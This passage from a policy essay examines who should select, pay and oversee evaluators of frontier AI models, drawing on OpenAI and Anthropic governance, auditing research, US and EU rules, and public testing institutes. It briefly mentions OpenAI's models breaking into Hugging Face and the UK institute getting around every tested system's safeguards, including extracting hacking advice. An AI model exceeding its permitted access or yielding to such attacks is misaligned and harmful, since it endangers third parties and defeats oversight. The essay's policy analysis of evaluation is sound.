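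WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduces Delaware's version. The committee belongs to the company's controlling non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can review safety and security practices across OpenAI and require changes "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

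This power is much stronger than anything in the Accord. In principle, a committee that can halt a release could hold it until an evaluator it chose had examined the model. But the powers that Delaware listed for the committee do not include appointing, paying or dismissing outside evaluators. In an earlier statement on safety practices, OpenAI treated independent testing as something for the company to arrange. Managers also make the ordinary release decisions. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks and makes recommendations, and then chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough.

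The agreements partly separate the committee from the business. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a requirement that at least two of the non-profit's directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board. The chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see what the board learns about safety decisions (Fortune, 2025).

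When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, called this the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained. This requirement partly answers the objection that directors owe their duty to the company and not to the public. However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

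### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic has gone further towards giving an independent body a say over evaluators, though that body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a committee of its board. The trust has places for five trustees and appoints four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic says it has insulated the trustees from any financial interest in the company. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy to give the trust power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers and to request a review itself.

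Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company selects the people who review its Risk Reports, which are its published assessments of how dangerous its models are. It consults the board on the selection and must obtain the trust's approval. It must look for reviewers who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and whose success doesn't depend entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, can't have a family member, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic. This partly addresses the personal ties that rules about fees miss.

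The trust's power is narrow. An external review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits too much for outsiders to judge it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. The approval clause applies to reviewers of Risk Reports, so it may not cover embedded evaluators such as Accenture. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it has followed its own procedures, and the policy doesn't require anyone to approve its choice of reviewer.

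The trust could also lose this power without its consent. Changes to the policy are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying it out), and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees appoint most of the directors, so a change they oppose is unlikely, but their veto is still weaker than one written into law.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the trust. But both bodies must approve the Risk Report when the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

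The table compares these powers with those of a US audit committee. "Not specified" means that the Accord's clauses, Delaware's list or Anthropic's policy on external review doesn't assign the power.

| Power | US audit committee (section 301) | Board committee under the Accord | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's board and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outside assessor | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Trust approves reviewers of Risk Reports; board is consulted |
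| Set the assessor's pay | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Receive the assessor's findings directly | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified; reviewers publish their findings |
| Stop a release | Not applicable | Not specified, but must ensure that problems are fixed | Yes | Only when the case rests heavily on comparison with competitors |

### Evidence that committees help

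Strong and weak audit committees were easiest to compare before 2002, when companies differed widely in how independent their committees were. In *Auditor Selection and Audit Committee Characteristics*, Abbott and Parker (2000) found that companies whose committees were independent and met at least twice a year were more likely to hire an auditor that specialised in their industry. Their explanation was that such directors want a better audit because they could lose money and reputation in a scandal. The result is some evidence against the worry that directors would choose less skilled evaluators than managers would.

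Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports*, studied whether companies dismissed auditors who had issued a going-concern report, a public warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers dread these reports because they may scare lenders and customers. Auditors who issued one for the first time were less likely to lose the client if its audit committee was more independent, had more experience of corporate governance and held less of the company's stock. The protective effect of independence grew over the period studied.

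This is the closest parallel in auditing to an evaluator reporting that a model is unsafe. Evaluators who expect the same protection from dismissal should be more willing to report what they find, although Carcello and Neal measured dismissals, not how many warnings auditors withheld.

Both studies are correlational. A company whose managers already welcome scrutiny may, for that reason, appoint independent directors, hire a specialist auditor and tolerate a harsh report. In that case, forcing a reluctant company to create a committee would achieve less than the studies suggest.

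### Evidence that managers keep their influence

The 2002 Act forced reluctant companies to create such committees, but later research found that managers kept much of their influence. Fiolleau and colleagues (2013), in *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?*, followed one company as it chose a new auditor. The audit committee had formal responsibility, but managers dominated the process, and the competing audit firms tried hard to show managers how responsive they would be. A single case can't establish how common this is, but it shows how managers can shape a decision that formally belongs to the committee. They meet the candidates and compare the bids, and by the time the directors vote, one firm may already be the obvious choice.

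Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 auditors from large firms for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*. The auditors thought audit committees had become more active and powerful since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but many still saw management as a major influence on which auditors companies hired and dismissed.

In *Who's Really in Charge?*, Beck and Mauldin (2014) looked for the same influence in audit fees during the recession that began in the late 2000s, when companies were pressing their auditors for discounts. Fees fell more at companies with a powerful chief financial officer and less at companies with a powerful audit committee. By law the committee set the fee at every company, but its actual control depended on its power relative to the chief financial officer's. A lower fee may buy fewer hours of work, which would reduce the chance of finding a problem.

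*Management Influence on Auditor Selection and Subsequent Impairments of Auditor Independence during the Post-SOX Period* (Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2015) found that companies still tended to appoint audit firms with which their executives had personal ties, and that management's influence over the selection was associated with weaker auditor independence afterwards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids a firm to audit a company whose top finance executives worked on that same audit for the firm in the previous year, but it does not restrict most older connections.

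### Whether AI company boards meet the conditions

The two groups of studies are compatible. The earlier studies found that more independent committees did better than less independent ones. The later studies looked at companies whose committees all had the formal power to choose the auditor, and found that managers could still get around it. Together they suggest that a committee improves the choice of auditor when it is active, has no stake in the outcome, is strong enough to resist the executives, and controls the search for candidates as well as the final vote. AI companies meet some of these conditions.

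Under the Accord, companies have so far committed only to aiming for one committee meeting a year, while Abbott and Parker's threshold was two. A committee that meets so rarely could hardly interview candidates, let alone supervise evaluators who work in the company every day.

Anthropic's trustees seem to have less of a financial conflict of interest than its directors or anyone at OpenAI. Directors of listed companies usually receive part of their pay in shares, and Carcello and Neal found that committees whose members held more stock protected auditors less. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to hold no shares. OpenAI's committee sits within a foundation that owns 26% of the company, according to Stokel-Walker, so a delayed release could reduce the foundation's wealth even if Kolter himself lost no money.

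OpenAI's overseers have more technical knowledge of AI than Anthropic's. OpenAI's chair is a specialist in machine learning, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* listed its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have the governance experience that Carcello and Neal found useful, but they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's staff for the technical knowledge needed to decide which of two teams is better at detecting a deceptive model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the company's trust also looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

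The greatest difficulty is the executives' power over the board. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't appoint. Its chief executive is a director, and its president chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. KSL reported that the president can sit on that committee because Nasdaq exempts companies under a single controlling holder from some of its rules. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At Meta, Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes, so any independent committee there consists of directors whom he can replace.

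OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal authority can have little force against a popular chief executive. Its board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so the episode doesn't show how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. But it gives directors reason to expect that they could lose their seats if they confront management. The committee received its written power to halt a release after these events, and the attorneys general now back that power.

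Even where an independent body has a say in choosing evaluators, managers control the search. At Anthropic, the company selects the reviewers and the trust approves them. The trustees can refuse a bad candidate, but they may never hear of a better one whom managers found too difficult, much as in the company that Fiolleau and colleagues followed. The trust's approval would mean more if it were required to consider several candidates, including some it found itself.

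A committee wouldn't remove personal ties either, because directors have them too. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, the original home of METR, which now evaluates OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Christiano helped choose METR. But if OpenAI's committee chose evaluators, he would need to recuse himself from any decision about METR, and the committee would have to decide without one of the few board members with the relevant expertise.

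Section 301 offers a ready remedy for some of these weaknesses, since it gives audit committees their own advisers and a budget that managers can't cut. As a listed company, Anthropic must have a committee with these powers for its financial accounts, because the Nasdaq exemption for controlled companies doesn't extend to audit committees. Its board could give its safety and risk committee the same powers over AI evaluators by resolution, without a new law or a change to the Accord.

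## The case for licensing evaluators or assigning them to developers

A board committee has to work alongside the executives it is meant to check, so some reformers would move part of the choice outside the company. They have two proposals, which people often confuse. Under licensing, a public authority decides which evaluators are fit for the work, and each developer chooses among them. Under assignment, a third party decides which evaluator examines which developer. Licensing can keep out evaluators who are incompetent or have obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator.

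Suppose five licensed evaluators would find and report 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 70% of serious problems. A developer that wants leniency would choose the first, and one that wants the most thorough examination would choose the last. Random assignment would give either developer an average of 53%. If all developers are one of these two kinds, random assignment would lead to a higher average than letting developers choose only if more than about 57% of them want leniency ((0.70 − 0.53) ÷ (0.70 − 0.40) ≈ 0.57).

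That comparison probably favors licensing too much. Developers with something to hide have the most reason to look for a lenient evaluator, so licensing works worst for the developers who most need a good evaluation. Experiments with assigned auditors in other industries suggest that the five percentages may also fall if evaluators have to compete for developers' business. An assigning body that chose evaluators on merit could also do better than a lottery.

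Before the 2008 financial crisis, the government licensed credit rating agencies but didn't assign them to banks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

### US laws and bills

No state law passed so far assigns evaluators to developers. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a form of licensing. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them over problems such as conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Developers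 don't have to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer over harm from its system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

An earlier version of the bill offered developers much more. According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if a designated organisation had certified its model, and anyone suing would have had to rebut that presumption. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to seek it from the organisation most willing to grant it.

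California's other new law, AB 1405, regulates auditors' conduct more than their competence. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the AI controls that state law requires. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must submit their certifications, standards and procedures but don't have to pass a test. Registered auditors can't audit their own work, and their staff can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An auditor must turn down a client if any financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, although an ordinary audit fee doesn't count. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead.

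Illinois did the reverse of California, requiring audits but not licensing auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement covers companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, gives it all the material it reasonably needs, and can't make payment depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether the company has complied with the Act, including by following its own safety framework, but doesn't newly test how dangerous the models are.

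The Illinois law also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture's business selling Claude services might not count if the term means only shares or loans. California's broader wording would make that partnership harder to defend if Accenture carried out an audit covered by AB 1405.

Connecticut will test licensing from October 2027 until March 2031 in a small pilot, in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs (Connecticut General Assembly analysis, 2026). Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, expects companies to volunteer because verification will give them supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) requires each applicant to propose its own definition of acceptable risk and the measurements and targets it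 will use. If the department approves applicants with very different thresholds, a developer could get the same legal benefit by choosing the least demanding one. A policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and could check whether companies mostly choose the same IVO.

Kalkar and colleagues also list three proposals, one from Ohio and two from Congress. The Ohio proposal would create a voluntary licence. Under the two federal proposals, as first published, evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department or its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would examine frontier developers or their models twice a year.

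By December, Congress had turned to other proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes two of them. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would have no choice of evaluator.

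| Law or bill | Status | Who decides which evaluators qualify | Is evaluation compulsory? | Does it assign evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law; applies from January 2029 | Nobody tests competence, but auditors must register | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | No authority named | Yes, every year | No |
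| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot from October 2027 | Department of Consumer Protection | No | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney general | No | None listed by Kalkar and colleagues |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Twice a year | None listed by Kalkar and colleagues |
| FRONTIER AI Act, first version | Introduced July 2026 | Commerce Department | Twice a year | None listed by Kalkar and colleagues |
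| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft, December 2026 | Federal government | Government evaluators work inside companies | Yes, in effect |

The state laws could still become stricter. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", and described California's laws as a first step towards requiring audits. A state that combined California's licensing with Illinois's annual audit requirement would have a full licensing system, but it would need a separate law to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators.

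### The European Union's rules

The EU lets developers choose the evaluators for routine evaluations, but the European Commission can appoint its own experts in some cases. The routine rules are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, good information security, and an agreement to protect any confidential business information it receives. Evaluators don't need a licence, and the developer decides who meets these criteria and appoints them.

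The Code makes two exceptions. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator for a given risk if its model is about as safe in that respect as a model that has already been through the full process, or safer. It also doesn't need one if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

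The second exception is sensible in a field with so few evaluators, but a reluctant developer could use it to avoid the requirement, because the developer judges whether any applicant was good enough. The developer must, however, justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Article 92 of the AI Act goes further by letting the AI Office evaluate a model itself. It may do so if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer has complied with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint experts who are independent of every AI provider and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer would still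 normally choose its own evaluator, and the Commission would assign one only after something had raised doubts.

### How routine assignment could work

Kalkar and colleagues have worked out how a third party could routinely assign evaluators. The following example applies their design to an imaginary developer, Halden, that wants to release a model called Heron.

Halden would already have paid a compulsory fee, which the law would charge developers in advance on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation their models were likely to need. A fund administrator within the body that licenses evaluators would collect the money. The administrator would have separate management, and neither developers nor evaluators would help run it. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget.

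When Heron is nearly ready, the administrator invites bids to test whether the model, with its safeguards on, could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Halden can suggest technical changes to the invitation but has no vote on who wins. Three licensed evaluators, Alder, Birch and Cedar, reply. Each bid is an evaluation plan that sets out the question, the exact version of the model, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The winning plan is the basis for the price and for what Halden must hand over.

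An allocation committee oversees the choice. Its members serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and step aside where they have one. The committee first checks each bid for technical quality, expertise, staffing and security. Alder's bid is the lowest, but Alder has nowhere secure to keep information about pathogens, so the committee rejects it before comparing prices. Birch and Cedar both qualify. Birch evaluated Halden's previous model, so the committee rotates the work and assigns Heron to Cedar.

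Halden complains that Cedar was harsh about a competitor's model. The committee rejects the complaint, because a company may object only to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Halden then shows that Cedar's biologist owns shares in a rival developer. That is a documented conflict, so the committee could ask Cedar to replace the biologist or could give the job to Birch.

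During the tests, Cedar asks for records of how often Heron's safeguards have failed in internal use. Halden refuses, so it must offer an alternative. If the two can't agree, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. If Cedar never gets enough evidence, it can report that, so Halden can't get a clean result by withholding the records.

The administrator pays Cedar in stages, for example when it finishes collecting data, when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits its final assessment. Before accepting the work, the administrator checks that certified people did it and either followed the plan or documented why they departed from it. It doesn't need to know whether Heron passed. Cedar gets the same amount either way, with no bonus for finding more faults.

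If Halden disputes the findings, the administrator appoints another licensed evaluator to review them and pays for the review from a reserve. Neither Halden nor Cedar can block the payment. Halden and the licensing body receive Cedar's full report, while the public gets a shorter statement of what Cedar examined, what it concluded and what it couldn't assess.

This design would remove Halden's control over selecting and paying the evaluator, and most of its control over access and publication. The proposal is much more complete than any of the laws, but it depends on an administrator, a licensing body and certifiers that don't yet exist or have no authority over AI evaluation. It also doesn't estimate the fees.

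In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what a large US company pays for its financial audit. Anthropic's pledge for evaluation capacity amounts to several times as much per year, so the largest developers could probably afford the contribution.

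Their fund would start sooner because it needs no new law. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would set it up, and an independent non-profit would run it. But a company that disliked its evaluator could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta can't take back the initial $130 million it put into the board's trust, but the board still needs Meta to add more. A compulsory fee avoids this problem. US drug companies, for instance, have had to pay fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992.

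### Skilled persons and credit ratings

British financial regulators already use a limited form of assignment. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to order a review of a bank or other regulated firm by a "skilled person", usually from an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The FCA can appoint the reviewer itself or let the regulated firm appoint one the FCA has nominated or approved, and the regulated firm pays in both cases.

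The first method is closer to licensing, though the regulator approves the person for that specific job, which leaves less room to shop around. The second is true assignment. Both let a regulator use outside expertise at no cost to taxpayers. In both, the reviewer knows that the regulator will read the report and may want to use the same firm again.

Skilled-person reviews are targeted, however, because the FCA orders one when it has a particular concern or needs particular information. An AI regulator with the same power could have appointed investigators after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, instead of leaving OpenAI to invite METR and Redwood. That power would have been less useful for finding a problem that nobody yet suspected. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea for the second opinion in their design, and note that someone would have to define what justifies ordering one.

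The United States came close to routinely assigning credit rating agencies to issuers. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. It would have created a majority-investor board to choose which agency gave the first rating to each structured security, the kind of product whose ratings had failed in the financial crisis. The board could have used a lottery or rotation and considered agencies' past accuracy, but it couldn't have asked issuers which agency they preferred. Issuers would still have paid the fee, and they could have bought further ratings from any agency.

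House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with section 939F, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea. The SEC had to set up an assignment system only if it judged one necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors. Critics told the SEC that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, that investors might think the government backed assigned ratings, and that a board would struggle to compare agencies' accuracy. In a December 2012 report, the SEC's staff recommended a public discussion. The SEC held one in May 2013 but never adopted the system.

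Because nobody tested Franken's plan, its rejection is no evidence that assignment would have failed. It does show how easily a legislature can approve assignment in principle but leave a regulator free to drop it. A law requiring AI evaluators to be assigned would be safer if it created the assigning body itself and set a date for it to start work.

### Overseeing the evaluators

Somebody also has to check the evaluators' work, whoever picks them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would write standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so a firm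 approved to audit cybersecurity wouldn't automatically be approved to audit biological risks.

Brundage and colleagues would leave the auditing to private organisations but try to reduce their incentive to be lenient. They want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, a cooling-off period for people moving between developers and auditors, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are. These assessments could begin before any law passes.

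An inspector deters bad work only if it catches enough of it. Suppose it reviews one evaluation in ten and recognises half of the lenient reports it reviews. A lenient report then has a 5% chance of being caught. If leniency brings in an extra $1 million of business, the penalty has to cost the evaluator more than $20 million to outweigh it ($1 million ÷ 0.05). Losing a licence might cost a big consulting firm that much, but a small evaluator may not be worth $20 million.

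The inspector could do better by choosing which evaluations to review. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a mix of random ones, those with the most serious consequences, and those that have drawn credible complaints. Evaluators would get a deadline to correct minor problems, while serious or repeated problems would halt their new assignments and put their licence at risk. These penalties would matter even more under the Great American AI Act, which would protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct.

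### Numbers, speed, incentives and capture

The shortage of evaluators is a serious problem for both proposals. A strict licence would exclude some of the few dozen organisations in the field, and conflict-of-interest rules would further reduce the number eligible for each job. If only two evaluators can assess a particular risk, a developer can predict which one will come next under rotation. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators for defined kinds of work, allow several to bid together, and set aside part of the fund for training and new entrants. These measures would take years to produce many more experts.

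The scarcity of skilled evaluators is another argument for assigning them. When developers choose, the best evaluators go to the companies that invite them, which may be the ones that least need watching. An assigning body could send the most capable team to the riskiest model. It couldn't force a team to accept, though, and a donor-funded group such as METR might prefer to set its own agenda.

Assignment could also be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release models about two months apart, or roughly 43 working days. If evaluators had 20 working days to bid, the developer had five to object, and testing took 20, as the AEF-1 standard says it often should, the process would take 45 working days. That is longer than the gap between releases, even without counting the committee's decision time.

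But an assigning body could assign an evaluator to a developer for a year or two and then rotate, rather than start again for every model. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotation after a set period, as UK rules require for the auditors of listed companies. The evaluator would already have its accounts and clearances when each new model arrived, and the long procedure would take place only once per term. The term shouldn't be much longer than two years, because that is long enough for evaluators and the developer's staff to become friendly.

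The critics of Franken's amendment were right to worry about incentives, because an evaluator that gets its turn whatever it does has little reason to invent a better test. Kalkar and colleagues would let past quality reviews influence later assignments, which restores some competition, with evaluators competing for the approval of the assigning body. But quality is hard to measure. Investors eventually learn whether a highly rated bond defaults, and there are enough bonds to give a rating agency a track record. Catastrophes caused by AI are rare, so an evaluator that misses the warning signs may look as good as one that catches them. Kalkar and colleagues also propose mixing proficiency tests into evaluators' ordinary work without their knowledge, which would measure skill more directly.

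Developers could also capture the body that does the licensing or assigning. It would need people who understand frontier AI, and many of them work for developers, used to, or hope to. SB 813 requires California's agency to convene working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what is technically feasible, but they have an interest in easy criteria. Politicians could interfere too, by appointing loyalists or cutting the budget. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of *AB 1405* (2025), the agency said that even an earlier plan to enrol auditors and take complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and judging technical bids would cost more than that.

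The PCAOB's history suggests this worry is realistic. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from current and former PCAOB employees, some of whom KPMG had hired. An AI evaluator that knew which of its reports an inspector would read could be lenient in the others.

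Capture of an assigning body would do more damage than one developer's bad choice because it could affect every evaluation. The body could limit the damage by publishing each assignment and the reasons for it, so outsiders could notice if the same developers kept getting the same lenient evaluators. Choosing randomly among qualified bidders would also leave little to influence at the final stage, but it would lose some of the benefit of matching the best evaluator to the hardest job.

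## The case for evaluators that developers neither hire nor pay

Under both licensing and assignment, developers still pay for their own evaluations, directly or through a fund. A stricter view is that developers should neither hire nor pay evaluators. Public institutes, which are taxpayer-funded government bodies, meet this standard, as do outsiders who live on donations or university salaries and choose what to examine.

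Public institutes and donor-funded evaluators don't lose a fee by reporting bad news, so both should be more willing to report what they find. But politicians decide who runs a public institute, donors can stop giving, and both usually need a developer's permission to examine anything that isn't publicly available.

### When public bodies should run evaluations themselves

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined how nine high-risk auditing regimes, nearly all American, divide the work between government and private auditors. The cases included aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. They split every audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then compared public bodies' involvement in these steps with how "critical" the audit was. An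 audit is critical if a failure could badly hurt third parties, the risks are poorly understood, a company's claims are expensive to verify, and the auditor has to see sensitive information.

Public bodies did more of the work where audits were more important and where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. Radio devices are numerous and comparatively harmless, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the devices' security, and the government only checks the auditors.

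The proposed explanation is a trade-off between independence and efficiency. Private auditors want repeat business, so they have reason to be lenient if the company selects them and thorough if a public body does. Government staff are the most independent, but public bodies are slow to hire and to change their methods. That slowness matters less when there are few products to check and one bad one could do great harm.

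Frontier AI resembles aviation in several of these respects. There are few developers, nobody can estimate the risks well, and a successful test may produce instructions for an attack. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in tests that affect national security or need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security and run tests that use only the model's ordinary interface. Even this division would require a large public body, perhaps with hundreds of staff in the United States or the EU.

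The study describes who audits what but doesn't measure whether public auditors find more problems. It assumes a regime works better when the type of auditor suits the industry. With only nine cases, the pattern could also have other causes, such as the secrecy that nuclear power inherited from weapons programmes. Aviation is also an imperfect model, because a public body with formal responsibility can still rely on the company if it lacks the staff to do the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

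In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from Oxford University's Martin School, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the narrower question of who should design the tests, as opposed to who should run them. They first rule out anyone who lacks the necessary expertise, security clearance, model access or money. Among those who remain, they would choose whoever can produce a working test fastest, unless the risk is grave enough for independence to matter more.

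They argue that a government institute should build the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because it may require classified information and deep access to the model. The institute should pay several outside groups to design a study of whether a model helps people towards a biological weapon using unclassified information, since this mainly requires knowledge of biology. It should also pay outside groups to design tests of hacking ability that use only the ordinary interface. For both of these, the government might also require developers to build tests, as long as others can verify them.

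A developer with a conflict of interest can still write a good test if other people can check that it works. Independence matters most when work is hard to check afterwards, and much of the work inside a developer is hard to check.

Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that institutes could negotiate with developers on behalf of private evaluators, so that the evaluators depend less on the developers' goodwill. But they warn against relying on an institute alone, because a government could cut the institute's budget. In 2026 the US institute kept its budget but largely stopped speaking publicly.

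### How the British and US institutes get access

Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers let it test models before release under voluntary agreements, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

The institute appeals to developers mainly because it is good at the work. Satariano and Mozur, in *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article published in Arabic in 2026, describe a staff of about 100 drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. Its attack team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of the latest version of ChatGPT. The institute gives such findings to the developer, which tries to fix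 the flaw and reports back. The institute also disclosed publicly, in its first trends report in December 2025, that it had found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

This arrangement suits both sides, which may be why it has lasted. But the institute needs the developers for access to unreleased models, even though they don't fund its salaries, so it has something to lose by embarrassing them, much as METR does.

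The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on cooperation. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that CAISI works with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and that its scientists examine models before release. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's $10 million annual budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, that budget would pay for 40 people, not the hundreds Stein and colleagues had in mind, and leave nothing for computing power.

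### Who runs the US centre

The Biden administration set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its emphasis from safety to innovation. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director in April 2026 and pushed him out after four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and surveillance.

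A former employee of a developer has a conflict of interest when testing that developer's models. But a director who recused himself from decisions about Anthropic could still have led the centre's work on other developers. Some officials thought the quarrel with Anthropic was the real reason for the dismissal, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

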